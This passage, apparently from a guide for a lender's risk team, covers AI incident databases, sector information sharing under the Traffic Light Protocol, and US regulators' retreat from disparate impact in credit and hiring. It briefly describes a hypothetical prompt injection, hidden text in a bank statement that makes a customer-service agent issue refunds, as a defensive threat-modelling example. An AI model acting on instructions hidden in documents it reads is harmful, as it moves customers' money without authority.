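Sidhu and colleagues add that an investigator would want to know which safeguards the company had documented, who approved the system and whether anyone had changed its permissions. They find no consensus on how much of this an incident report should contain, or even on whether reports should explain causes or only identify cases worth investigating. Mandatory reports to authorities may eventually contain more detail, but they will not necessarily be public.

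An incident, like an ATLAS technique, can suggest an attack path for the lender's threat model, but the lender can only find out whether the attack would work by testing it on a copy of the agent.

The lender should also keep its own logs for long enough. Some developers delete conversations after 30 days by default. If the lender did the same and then read about an attack that began five months earlier, it could not check whether anyone had tried the same thing on its agent.

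### When nothing matches

Kornilova and colleagues warn that "absence of a matching incident is not evidence of absence of risk", so if the lender searches for incidents involving models like its scoring model and finds none, that is not a reason to lower the likelihood in the threat model.

The warning is slightly too strong, because it depends on the kind of harm. If a robotaxi killed a pedestrian in San Francisco, the databases would almost certainly record it, so finding no such entry would be evidence that it hadn't happened. Harms from credit scoring are much less likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass: it must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. One harm they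 consider unlikely to pass comes from a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

If each of the six filters let through half of the cases that reached it, about one case in 64 would end up in the database. With 50 real cases, the chance of finding no entry would still be about 45%. The true figures are unknown, but a US applicant who is refused a loan usually has no way to compare the decision with anyone else's, so the first two filters alone could remove most cases.

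Other gaps in the records support the same conclusion. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. The lender's scoring company is probably too small to attract much coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, finds that slowly accumulating harms rarely produce a reportable event. A scoring model that gives thousands of people slightly worse terms would cause this kind of harm. Near misses are mostly absent too. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them.

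The analyst should therefore record the search date, databases and terms, and leave the likelihood unchanged. The ranking tool's likelihood stays at "Unknown" until the supplier shares test results or the lender runs its own test, for example by submitting matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age.

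## Information shared in confidence within a sector

Companies rarely publish the logs, permissions and near misses that a risk team most needs after another organisation's AI fails. Some will share these details with other firms in their industry if nobody can trace them back to the company. In the US they mostly do this through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which are membership bodies for sectors such as finance, healthcare and water. The lender could probably join FS-ISAC, which covers financial services.

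### How one firm's report becomes an alert

Suppose the lender finds that hidden text in an uploaded bank statement made its agent start six refunds. If it belonged to an ISAC, its report would typically go through four steps:

1. The lender's analyst writes down the hidden text, what the agent did and how staff noticed, and removes the borrower's details.
2. The analyst submits the report and chooses whether other members will see the lender's name.
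3. The center's analysts check that the report makes sense and compare it with others. If a second firm sent in the same text last week, someone is probably trying it across the sector, which neither firm could have known alone.
4. The center sends its members an alert with the text to search for, a recommended defence and a label that limits who else may read it.

Anonymity makes firms more willing to report, but alerts must then leave out details that could identify the firm. If only one lender offers refunds by chat, the alert can't mention refunds without identifying that lender. Other members would then struggle to judge whether their own agents were at risk.

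ISACs work on longer-term problems as well as incidents. Testifying for the Space ISAC before a House subcommittee, Visner (2026) described a watch center that is being extended to countries including Japan and the UK so that it can follow incidents around the clock. The ISAC also runs working groups on subjects such as quantum security. A firm considering an ISAC for its AI information should ask about incident reporting and working groups separately, since an active working group doesn't mean that members are reporting incidents.

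### Who may pass an alert on

The label on an alert comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) gives the current definitions. For an alert about hidden text in bank statements, they would work out roughly like this:

| Label | Who may see it | What the lender's analyst could do |
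|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it | Tell nobody else, including the engineer who runs the agent |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Tell the engineer and the head of customer service |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | The same, since the lender has no "clients" in this sense |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Send it to analysts at other lenders and to the lender's suppliers |
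| CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

"Clients" here means only people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. The lender's borrowers are not clients in this sense, so the lender can't forward an AMBER alert to warn them.

The rule on suppliers is more awkward, because the lender may not pass an AMBER alert to a company that provides it with a service unless the originator gives permission. That includes the developer whose model it rents, which may be the only party able to fix the problem. CISA suggests asking the originator to add a note to the alert allowing wider sharing, to make a formal agreement naming the extra recipients, or to give permission each time. The formal agreement is probably best for the lender, because it can name all three AI suppliers before anything urgent happens.

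An ordinary member also can't forward an AMBER item to another member, although the center's management can send it to all of them. Two members who have both received the item may discuss it freely. The default is the opposite in conversation, where listeners should treat unlabelled information as CLEAR, so the lender's analyst has to give the label before describing the refund attack on a members' call.

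TLP is not legally binding, so any enforceable duty of confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the membership agreement. Auditors and suppliers may ask to read the threat model, so the lender should put the details of an AMBER alert in a restricted note and include only a reference number in the threat model.

### What the centers have published on AI

Most of what the finance, health and IT centers have made public about AI is guidance. In March 2025, FS-ISAC's AI Risk Working Group, made up of AI and security specialists from financial firms, released "Charting the Course of AI", a paper to help firms anticipate the difficulties of introducing generative AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC releases guidance for implementing AI solutions* (2025). The group's catalogue on the FS-ISAC website also covers deepfakes, data governance and technical frameworks that firms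 can adapt to their size.

FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), dated 19 April, has the more urgent title "Sector Risk Advisory". It responds to announcements that the newest AI models can find software flaws and chain them into working attacks, and it recommends a fundamental shift in how firms handle vulnerabilities. This is still guidance. It concerns attackers who use AI on ordinary software, so the lender should give it to whoever updates the agent's framework. (The advisory has the label "TLP WHITE", the old name for CLEAR, nearly four years after FIRST dropped it.)

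The health center's list of resources includes a title on frontier AI and vendor risk, a subject that also matters to the lender, which buys two of its three systems. IT-ISAC, the IT center, has forums for AI threats and often discusses them in its technical committee and special interest groups, but those discussions are for members.

None of these papers would answer the lender's first question, whether anyone outside a test has made a customer service agent move money. Members may still have an answer, because an alert about a real attack would probably be AMBER or GREEN, and outsiders would never see it. Before paying to join, the lender should ask FS-ISAC how many alerts in the past year described an attack on a member's own AI system, rather than phishing or deepfakes. The center could give that number without revealing anything about the victims.

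### Two channels for AI incidents

MITRE, which publishes ATLAS, runs an exchange that covers only AI. MITRE (2024) announced its AI Incident Sharing initiative on 2 October 2024, after a project with more than 15 companies and other organisations, including FS-ISAC, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership, and members receive anonymised data on incidents in AI systems in real use.

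The initiative covers accidents as well as attacks, so in principle the lender could also report its agent's false fee waivers. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the data format, which builds on STIX 2.1, the standard MITRE also uses for ATLAS. The paper identifies four kinds of information as vital for better defences: the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Public records are usually weakest on detection, which the lender would need to know about to judge whether its alarm on daily refunds would catch the same attack.

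MITRE compares the initiative to CVE and to a programme it runs for sharing aviation safety data. Both comparisons describe what MITRE hopes the initiative will become. CVE publishes tens of thousands of records a year, but MITRE does not appear to have published how many AI incidents the initiative has received or how many members it has. The lender can test the initiative's usefulness with little effort by submitting its own incident and seeing what information it receives in return.

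Organisations can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the US government through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and foreign governments. In January 2025, CISA published a JCDC playbook that, according to the agency, explains how partners can share this information, which protections apply, and what CISA does with reports. Sharing is voluntary, and organisations that are not yet partners can ask to join.

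The playbook would help the lender most before an incident, when there is time to agree who may contact CISA and what they may send. The lender can be less sure how much help CISA would give in return. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to take part in planning the federal response to AI threats.

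### Whether AI needs its own center

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was going through the agencies and there was no timeline, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials wanted to avoid duplicating private groups' work. The center does not appear to have opened since.

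IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the government shouldn't create a separate ISAC for AI, because AI is one of many tools that attackers use and nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or malware. The government can already send intelligence on AI threats to the existing centers, which exchange it through the National Council of ISACs and know how a threat affects their own members.

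The case for a new center is that every sector now uses AI, often the same few models. AI companies could share information about threats, including flaws in the models themselves, and brief the government, which could then warn everyone else.

IT-ISAC's argument is strong for attacks that merely use AI but weaker for attacks on AI models. A payslip forged with AI is lending fraud, which other lenders know most about. But if someone found wording that reliably made the lender's rented model ignore its instructions, the same wording might work at hospitals and retailers on the same day, and FS-ISAC would hear only from financial firms. Only the model's developer could see the attacks across all sectors.

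But a new center would help only if developers told it things they don't already tell others, and membership alone wouldn't oblige them to. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since an AI-ISAC could compete with it for members. Daniel, who is less sure than either side, told CyberScoop in *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* that phishing done with AI may turn out to be just phishing, or may be fundamentally different in a way that calls for new ways of sharing.

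### Gold Eagle and the White House task force

While the AI-ISAC was still pending, the administration set up a narrower body called Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury to form it within 30 days. The Treasury manages Gold Eagle and CISA contributes. Outsiders can use a platform that the government developed with Carnegie Mellon University to report flaws they have found with AI. The White House (2026) said in July that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities.

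Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes the group as linking leading AI developers with providers of essential services, partly so that they don't duplicate each other's searches. For the lender, this should mean faster fixes for flaws such as those in Langflow. The lender probably won't learn from the group about an agent that paid refunds on a stranger's instructions, unless a product flaw allowed it.

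On 4 October President Trump announced a task force on AI's security risks, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure, AI firms and civil society. Geller (2026) reported the next day, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that CISA had no visible part in it. A month later Geller (2026) found, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group. Experts in the second article warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, the agency that normally deals with them.

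At the task force's meeting on 12 November, members discussed how to encourage critical sectors, including banking, to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). They also discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. These standards could matter more to the lender than any sharing group, because they might lead the developer of its model to disclose what it knows. So far these are discussions, and the lender has nothing to sign up for.

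### Legal protection for sharing

A firm that describes an attack on itself risks giving evidence to regulators and to people who might sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", but distinct from the agency CISA) reduces that risk by giving firms legal safeguards when they share threat data with each other and with the federal government. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, as The Express Tribune explains.

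The protection covers information about cyber threats. The hidden text from the bank statement would very likely qualify, but a test result showing that the ranking tool places qualified older applicants low almost certainly would not, because it describes no attack. The lender's lawyers would therefore have good reason to stop anyone sharing that result with other employers, even in confidence, so an ISAC is a poor place to look for such results.

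The law has also become unreliable. It lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown, and in September 2026 Congress extended it only to 11 December (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the liability protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

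On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill, running to 19 March, that would extend the law again. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, notes that the law has lapsed a handful of times in two years. Paul is giving up the chair, so a longer renewal may be easier next year. Until then, the lender's sharing procedure should begin by checking that the law is in force that day. If it isn't, the analyst can still receive alerts, but a lawyer should read anything the analyst sends out.

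Companies have also lost a legal protection for meetings with the government. DHS scrapped its old advisory council for critical infrastructure in 2025 and set up a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. The old council shielded participants from liability so that executives could discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory trouble. The new charter omits this protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must deal with the legal exposure that keeps companies from talking. A mid-sized lender would seldom sit on such a council, so the loss would affect it mainly through less substantive advice from the people who do.

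### What members gain

There is little public evidence that ISAC members suffer fewer or smaller losses. IT-ISAC recalls that people thought ISACs ineffective not long ago and considers their value proven, but it gives no figures. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew the 2015 law. These groups evidently value the legal protection, but signing a letter takes little effort and doesn't show how many attacks sharing has stopped. Comparing members with non-members wouldn't settle the question either, because firms that join probably have better security teams to begin with.

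Free-riding is the obvious weakness. The lender might spend two days of an analyst's and a lawyer's time reporting the refund attack and learn little from its own report. The benefit goes to other members, who have the same reason not to report attacks on themselves. Anonymity reduces the burden of reporting but doesn't remove it. MITRE's exchange offers a better incentive by considering organisations for membership when they submit something, although one submission may be enough to get in.

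An information-sharing group can be useful even when most members contribute nothing. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 lenders each face a new kind of attack on their AI agents once every two years, and only 5% of victims report it. Members would see five reports a year, while a lender relying on its own experience would see one attack every two years. Membership would give that lender ten times as many cases, if the reports contained enough detail to use.

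Smaller firms should gain the most from sharing within the sector because they see the fewest attacks themselves, but they are also the least able to use what they receive. A bank with a full security team can test an alert on its agent the same afternoon, while a lender with two analysts may not open it until the following week. A few alerts chosen to match its inventory are more useful to such a firm than the whole feed.

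### What a firm can do without joining

Some firms can't afford ISAC membership or don't belong to a sector that has an ISAC. They can still read the centers' public guidance, including FS-ISAC's April advisory, and they can submit incidents to MITRE and ask to join CISA's collaborative.

The TLP definitions give a small lender two other ways to receive this information. A company that sells security services may pass AMBER alerts to the clients who need them, so a lender that already pays for outside monitoring should ask whether its provider belongs to FS-ISAC. A member may also share GREEN items with peers in its sector, so an analyst at a larger bank may forward them to an analyst at the lender.

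A handful of similar lenders could also hold a monthly call about their agents. They should agree on a default TLP label and write down what each member may repeat. A lawyer should set limits on the discussion, because competitors who moved from prompt injection to loan pricing would have an antitrust problem. The group would see far fewer attacks than an ISAC, but its members could ask each other what an agent was allowed to do, a detail that anonymised alerts may have to omit.

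## US federal regulators of credit, employment and trade

Information-sharing groups rarely circulate evidence that a firm's AI treats people unfairly, because the firm's lawyers would object. A federal agency can demand documents and testimony without the firm's agreement, and it usually publishes its allegations when it sues or settles.

Three agencies matter most to the lender. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces rules on consumer credit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the laws against discrimination at work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, including those of some lenders.

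During 2025 and 2026 all three regulators gave up disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without an adequate business reason. This theory is the one best suited to challenging a scoring model or ranking tool that nobody designed to discriminate. Before reacting to such news, the lender has to know what kind of document it is about.

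### How much weight a legal document has

| Document | What it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law that Congress passed | Everyone it covers, until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down |
| Judgment | A court's decision in a case | The parties, and often lower courts in later cases |
| Final rule | An agency's regulation, normally issued after public comment | Everyone it covers, unless a court sets it aside |
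| Consent order | A settlement with legal force | The company that agreed to it |
| Guidance or policy statement | An agency's reading of the law, or its enforcement plans | Usually nobody outside the agency |
| Complaint | An agency's allegations | Nobody yet |
| Subpoena | A demand for documents or testimony | The recipient, who has to respond |
| Speech | An official's opinion | Nobody |

Agency guidance can carry little legal weight. In the first footnote of its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, from August 2026, the FTC wrote that the statement binds neither the agency nor the public and does not override federal, state or local law. In any case it brings, the FTC still has to prove that a company broke an existing statute or rule.

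A final rule carries much more weight, but courts can still reject the agency's interpretation of the statute, even if the agency followed every rulemaking step. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts decide for themselves what a statute means.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas don't establish that anything is wrong with the model the lender's agent uses, but the lender rents that model from a large developer and should ask the developer whether the inquiry covers it.

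A source with little legal weight can still be useful evidence. A complaint binds nobody, but it may describe how a company trained a model and what its staff knew, whereas a statute contains no facts about any AI system. The lender should take its duties from the sources at the top of the table and learn what can go wrong mostly from complaints and orders.

### Five questions for reading an order

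An analyst who isn't a lawyer can get most of the value from an order by answering five questions:

1. What conduct did the agency allege?
2. Which duty did that conduct breach?
3. What evidence did the agency have?
4. What remedy did it obtain?
5. Do we do the same thing?

The FTC's order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, is a good case for practising triage. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) summarises it and several other cases.

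The FTC alleged that Workado falsely advertised its detector. Workado told customers that it had developed the detector on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that this made it more accurate for average users. The FTC also alleged that the company advertised 98% accuracy.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices, so a company that makes a factual claim about a product needs adequate support for it. The FTC did not argue that detecting AI text is unlawful or that the detection tool had to reach a particular accuracy.

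The FTC compared Workado's advertising with how the company had built the model. Workado had trained or fine-tuned it mainly to classify academic writing. In independent testing, the model was 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance.

The remedy bars Workado from making false, misleading or unsupported claims in future. The absence of a large payment doesn't show that the FTC thought the case trivial, because the size of a payment depends partly on which legal route is open. The FTC told a Senate committee in *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that it used to obtain most refunds for defrauded consumers under one section of its statute, until the Supreme Court ruled that the section doesn't allow this.

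The lender has to answer the fifth question twice. As a business that talks to borrowers, it might have written on its website that the customer service agent gives "accurate answers about your account". Staff who review the chats find wrong answers about debts every week, so the lender's own records would contradict that claim, and someone in marketing should change it.

The lender is also a customer, as Workado's buyers were, and the scoring model it buys could easily have the same mismatch between training data and use as Workado's detector of AI-written essays. Suppose the scoring company developed its model on credit card holders and the lender makes personal loans to people with short credit histories. The advertised accuracy might be true for the first group and badly wrong for the second. The chief credit officer should ask the supplier which borrowers it tested the model on and how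 the model performed on borrowers like the lender's own.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the 1974 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that turns down an applicant must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements ECOA, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, because that doesn't explain what lowered the score.

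The lender's scoring model returns the main reasons with each score. In a simple points system, the supplier can read these reasons from the points lost. An applicant might lose 40 points for a short credit history and 25 for high card balances. With a complex model, the supplier has to estimate how much each factor mattered, for example by replacing the applicant's card balances with a typical figure and checking how much the score changes. If the factors interact, two reasonable methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

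The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender can't pick the closest item from the regulation's sample list if that item isn't the real reason. The CFPB has since withdrawn much of its guidance, including 67 documents in a single notice in May 2025, so a lender whose procedures cite a circular should check that it is still in force. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute, so it would still apply even if the CFPB withdrew every circular.

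The lender can check the reasons with fairly little work if its supplier cooperates. An analyst takes 50 recent refusals, changes the factor named as the main reason in each to a favourable value, and has the supplier score the applications again. If the score hardly moves in ten of the 50, the lender has probably been giving those applicants the wrong reason. The supplier retrains the model twice a year, so the lender would have to repeat the check after each retraining. This is another use for the right to test the model, which the chief credit officer has to consider before the contract renewal in June.

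### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977, under the name "effects test". Its official commentary warned that even neutral factors in a credit-scoring system could be challenged on this ground. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of 22 April, deletes the test and that warning, and adds a statement that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact claims. It also changes the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not cover the duty to give reasons.

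The CFPB bases its argument on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action, such as the employment statute, which covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex, age and other characteristics, and the CFPB finds no reference to effects in those words. It is also concerned that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will consider race or sex when they design their policies.

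Opponents answer that the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on discriminatory effects under a section of the Fair Housing Act that, like ECOA, doesn't mention effects. The CFPB acknowledges this but thinks the court's explanation was too brief to offer much guidance. Opponents also point out that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider whether a violation was intentional, which would be strange if every violation had to be intentional. They also cite a 1976 Senate report, according to which courts and agencies may consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB accepts that the report supports the effects test but gives more weight to the text of the statute.

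Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many commenters argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a lender uses an automated model. Under the new rule, an applicant whom the scoring model underrates would have to show that somebody chose the model, or one of its inputs, in order to discriminate. Supporters replied that deliberately using a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, remains illegal. That is true, but the ban doesn't cover a pattern that a model picked up from past loans without anyone noticing.

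Nobody can say with confidence which reading the courts will adopt, because the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Commenters on both sides agreed that one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has directly accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, and that others have only assumed that the law allows them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, also describes the courts' response as unclear.

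Two lawsuits are under way. In one, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for bias and so have a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the new rule, which took effect on 21 July, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

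Some of the criticism concerns procedure rather than the meaning of ECOA. In National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, a critic of the rule notes that the agency admitted it often lacked the data to quantify costs and benefits. If a court set the rule aside for that reason, the CFPB could try again with better analysis, and the lender would have learned nothing about what ECOA means.

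Two further organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their case that discrimination persists, including in products that use AI. The press release cites 2023 evidence that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score and income. This is serious evidence about mortgage lending, but it doesn't show how any particular AI model treats personal loan applicants.

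### Hiring

In the best-known federal case on automated hiring, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle EEOC allegations that its software used simple age cutoffs to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered this by applying twice with different birth dates but otherwise identical details. Only the application with the later birth date led to an interview.

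The alleged rule in iTutorGroup used age directly, so the case was about intentional discrimination, and the retreat from disparate impact would not have protected the company. The lender's ranking tool is a harder case because nobody wrote an age limit into it, and any bias would come from the lender's past hiring decisions. iTutorGroup is therefore more useful to the lender as a model for a test, because submitting matched pairs of applications works whether or not the bias is deliberate.

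The EEOC also published guidance on checking AI hiring tools for unequal results, in which it warned employers that they could be responsible for a tool someone else had built. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the EEOC stopped pursuing such claims.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced that its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, had found the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. The office reasoned that the guidelines pressured employers to consider race to avoid liability. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A claimant must show that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an alternative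 that would work equally well for the employer with less unequal results.

Law firms quickly cautioned employers against overstating the opinion's effect. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says, despite its title, that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court finding nor new legislation. Sullivan & Cromwell also says that it does not bind courts. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* says that private claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise, and that employers should keep documenting why they need their screening practices.

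The opinion concerns Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The lender's threat model is about older applicants, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects them instead. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2005, in a case the CFPB discusses in its rule. Two federal appeals courts have since held that only existing employees, not job applicants, can bring such claims. The lender's position on age was therefore uncertain before June 2026, and the opinion did little to change it.

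Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates decisions about whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintended bias. Suppose the lender tests its ranking tool and finds that lowering the cut-off would hide far fewer older applicants without making the recruiters' shortlist any worse. That is the kind of alternative a claimant needs, so if the lender then left the cut-off alone, it would be in a worse legal position than if it had never run the test.

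The lender should still run the test, because otherwise it can't know whether the tool is hiding good applicants. But the head of personnel should agree beforehand to act on the result, and a lawyer should help plan the work.

Seyfarth, another law firm, reports that EEOC chair Andrea Lucas expects the commission to address the guidelines on employee selection in a future proposal. The lender should watch for that proposal, which could carry more weight than the opinion if it led to a final rule.

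### False claims, accuracy and the FTC

In the FTC's most important order on harm from an AI system, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in December 2023 to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that the company had not properly tested the system's accuracy or taken other reasonable steps to prevent harm. The lender's ranking tool has the same weakness, since the lender uses it without any test results.

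More recent cases are mostly about what sellers say. DiResta describes three besides Workado:

| Company | What the FTC alleged was false | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | Buyers would earn a substantial income from online shops that used its AI software | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended; ban on selling business opportunities |
| Air AI | Buyers would earn substantial income and could rely on refund guarantees | $18 million judgment; ban on selling business opportunities |
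| A media conglomerate, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works | An "AI-powered" service targeted advertisements using conversations that smart devices picked up | $880,000 from the conglomerate and $25,000 from each of the others |

In the last case, according to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists. None of these cases concerns a lender's scoring model, so they don't answer the lender's second intelligence question. They are a reason to doubt suppliers' promises and to get any important accuracy claim written into the contract.

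Older statutes also apply to inaccurate automated decisions. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (July 14, 2026)*, a law firm's newsletter, describes a $2.25 million settlement with a company that screens tenants for landlords. The FTC alleged that the company lacked reasonable procedures to make its reports accurate and failed to investigate disputes properly. The case is not specifically about AI, but it is closer to credit scoring than most AI cases.

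The FTC can also set aside its own orders. It had barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering any service for generating customer reviews. In December 2025 it set that order aside because it had never alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive reviews itself or knew that its users would. The government's AI Action Plan had required the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. An analyst who finds an order in an old article should therefore check that it is still in force before passing it on.

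On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC reasons that developers advertise their systems as aiming for the best possible answer, so a developer that quietly steers the output towards some other goal deceives its customers. It also argues that a company can't defend itself by pointing to a state law that required the steering.

Consumer Finance Monitor warns lenders and their suppliers that adjusting a model to reduce bias might count as suppressing accuracy. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the advocacy group Free Press also sees a threat to models that correct for bias. The danger seems manageable for the lender because, under the proposal, a clear and prominent disclosure can prevent deception. If the scoring company adjusts its model to treat groups more equally, it should say so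 openly and show the effect on accuracy.

The proposal is more lenient about hallucinations. The FTC does not regard false output as a violation in itself, although misleading customers about how often it occurs could be one. The CFPB took a stricter view of financial chatbots in 2023, saying that a wrong answer may break the law where the law requires the information to be accurate. If the agent misinforms a borrower about a debt, the borrower could still rely on such requirements.

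The proposal carries little legal weight. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that it came almost four months late, after Colorado had replaced the state law that prompted much of the concern. Comments closed on 31 July, and on 19 August DiResta still described the statement as proposed. The lender should ask its supplier about adjustments now, but it has no final policy to comply with.

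The FTC's disparate-impact statement followed on 7 August, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (August 11, 2026)* (2026). The agency will no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, though it will still pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA. It also dropped its earlier position that discrimination can be an "unfair" practice under Section 5, a change Consumer Finance Monitor considers just as significant. At the same time, the FTC announced that it had eased obligations from earlier settlements for two car dealership groups, Napleton and Passport, and for a former manager at a third. The announcement did not include Rite Aid.

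### When an agency stops enforcing a theory

The lender has good reason to lower its estimate of its legal risk. The CFPB and the FTC have both declared that ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims, so either would have to reverse itself before suing the lender on that ground. ECOA also protects a lender that acts in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. It is uncertain how far this would protect a lender that had stopped checking its model altogether, but it should give some protection. Spending money to defend against an unlikely federal case leaves the lender less for stopping refund fraud.

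The FTC also argues that unequal results don't prove unfair treatment. A gap in approval rates may reflect differences in income or debt that arose long before anyone applied for a loan. The evidence can be weak too, because lenders often don't know applicants' race and investigators estimate it from surnames and addresses. The FTC's statement quotes criticism that this method has high error rates for minorities.

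Those are fair objections to treating every gap as discrimination, but they don't show that a given model is accurate. The lender can partly test accuracy separately by comparing repayment among borrowers who received the same score. If recent immigrants repay more often than the rest, the model underrates them, and the lender is treating people unfairly and turning away good customers. It would want to know this even if no law required it. The comparison covers only people who received loans, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

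The new rule changed what the CFPB may enforce, but the model worked the same way on 22 July as on 20 July, and every applicant's score stayed the same. The agencies did not change the statutes either. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a law, and that disparate impact is written into Title VII. State authorities and private claimants can still act on their own readings of the statutes.

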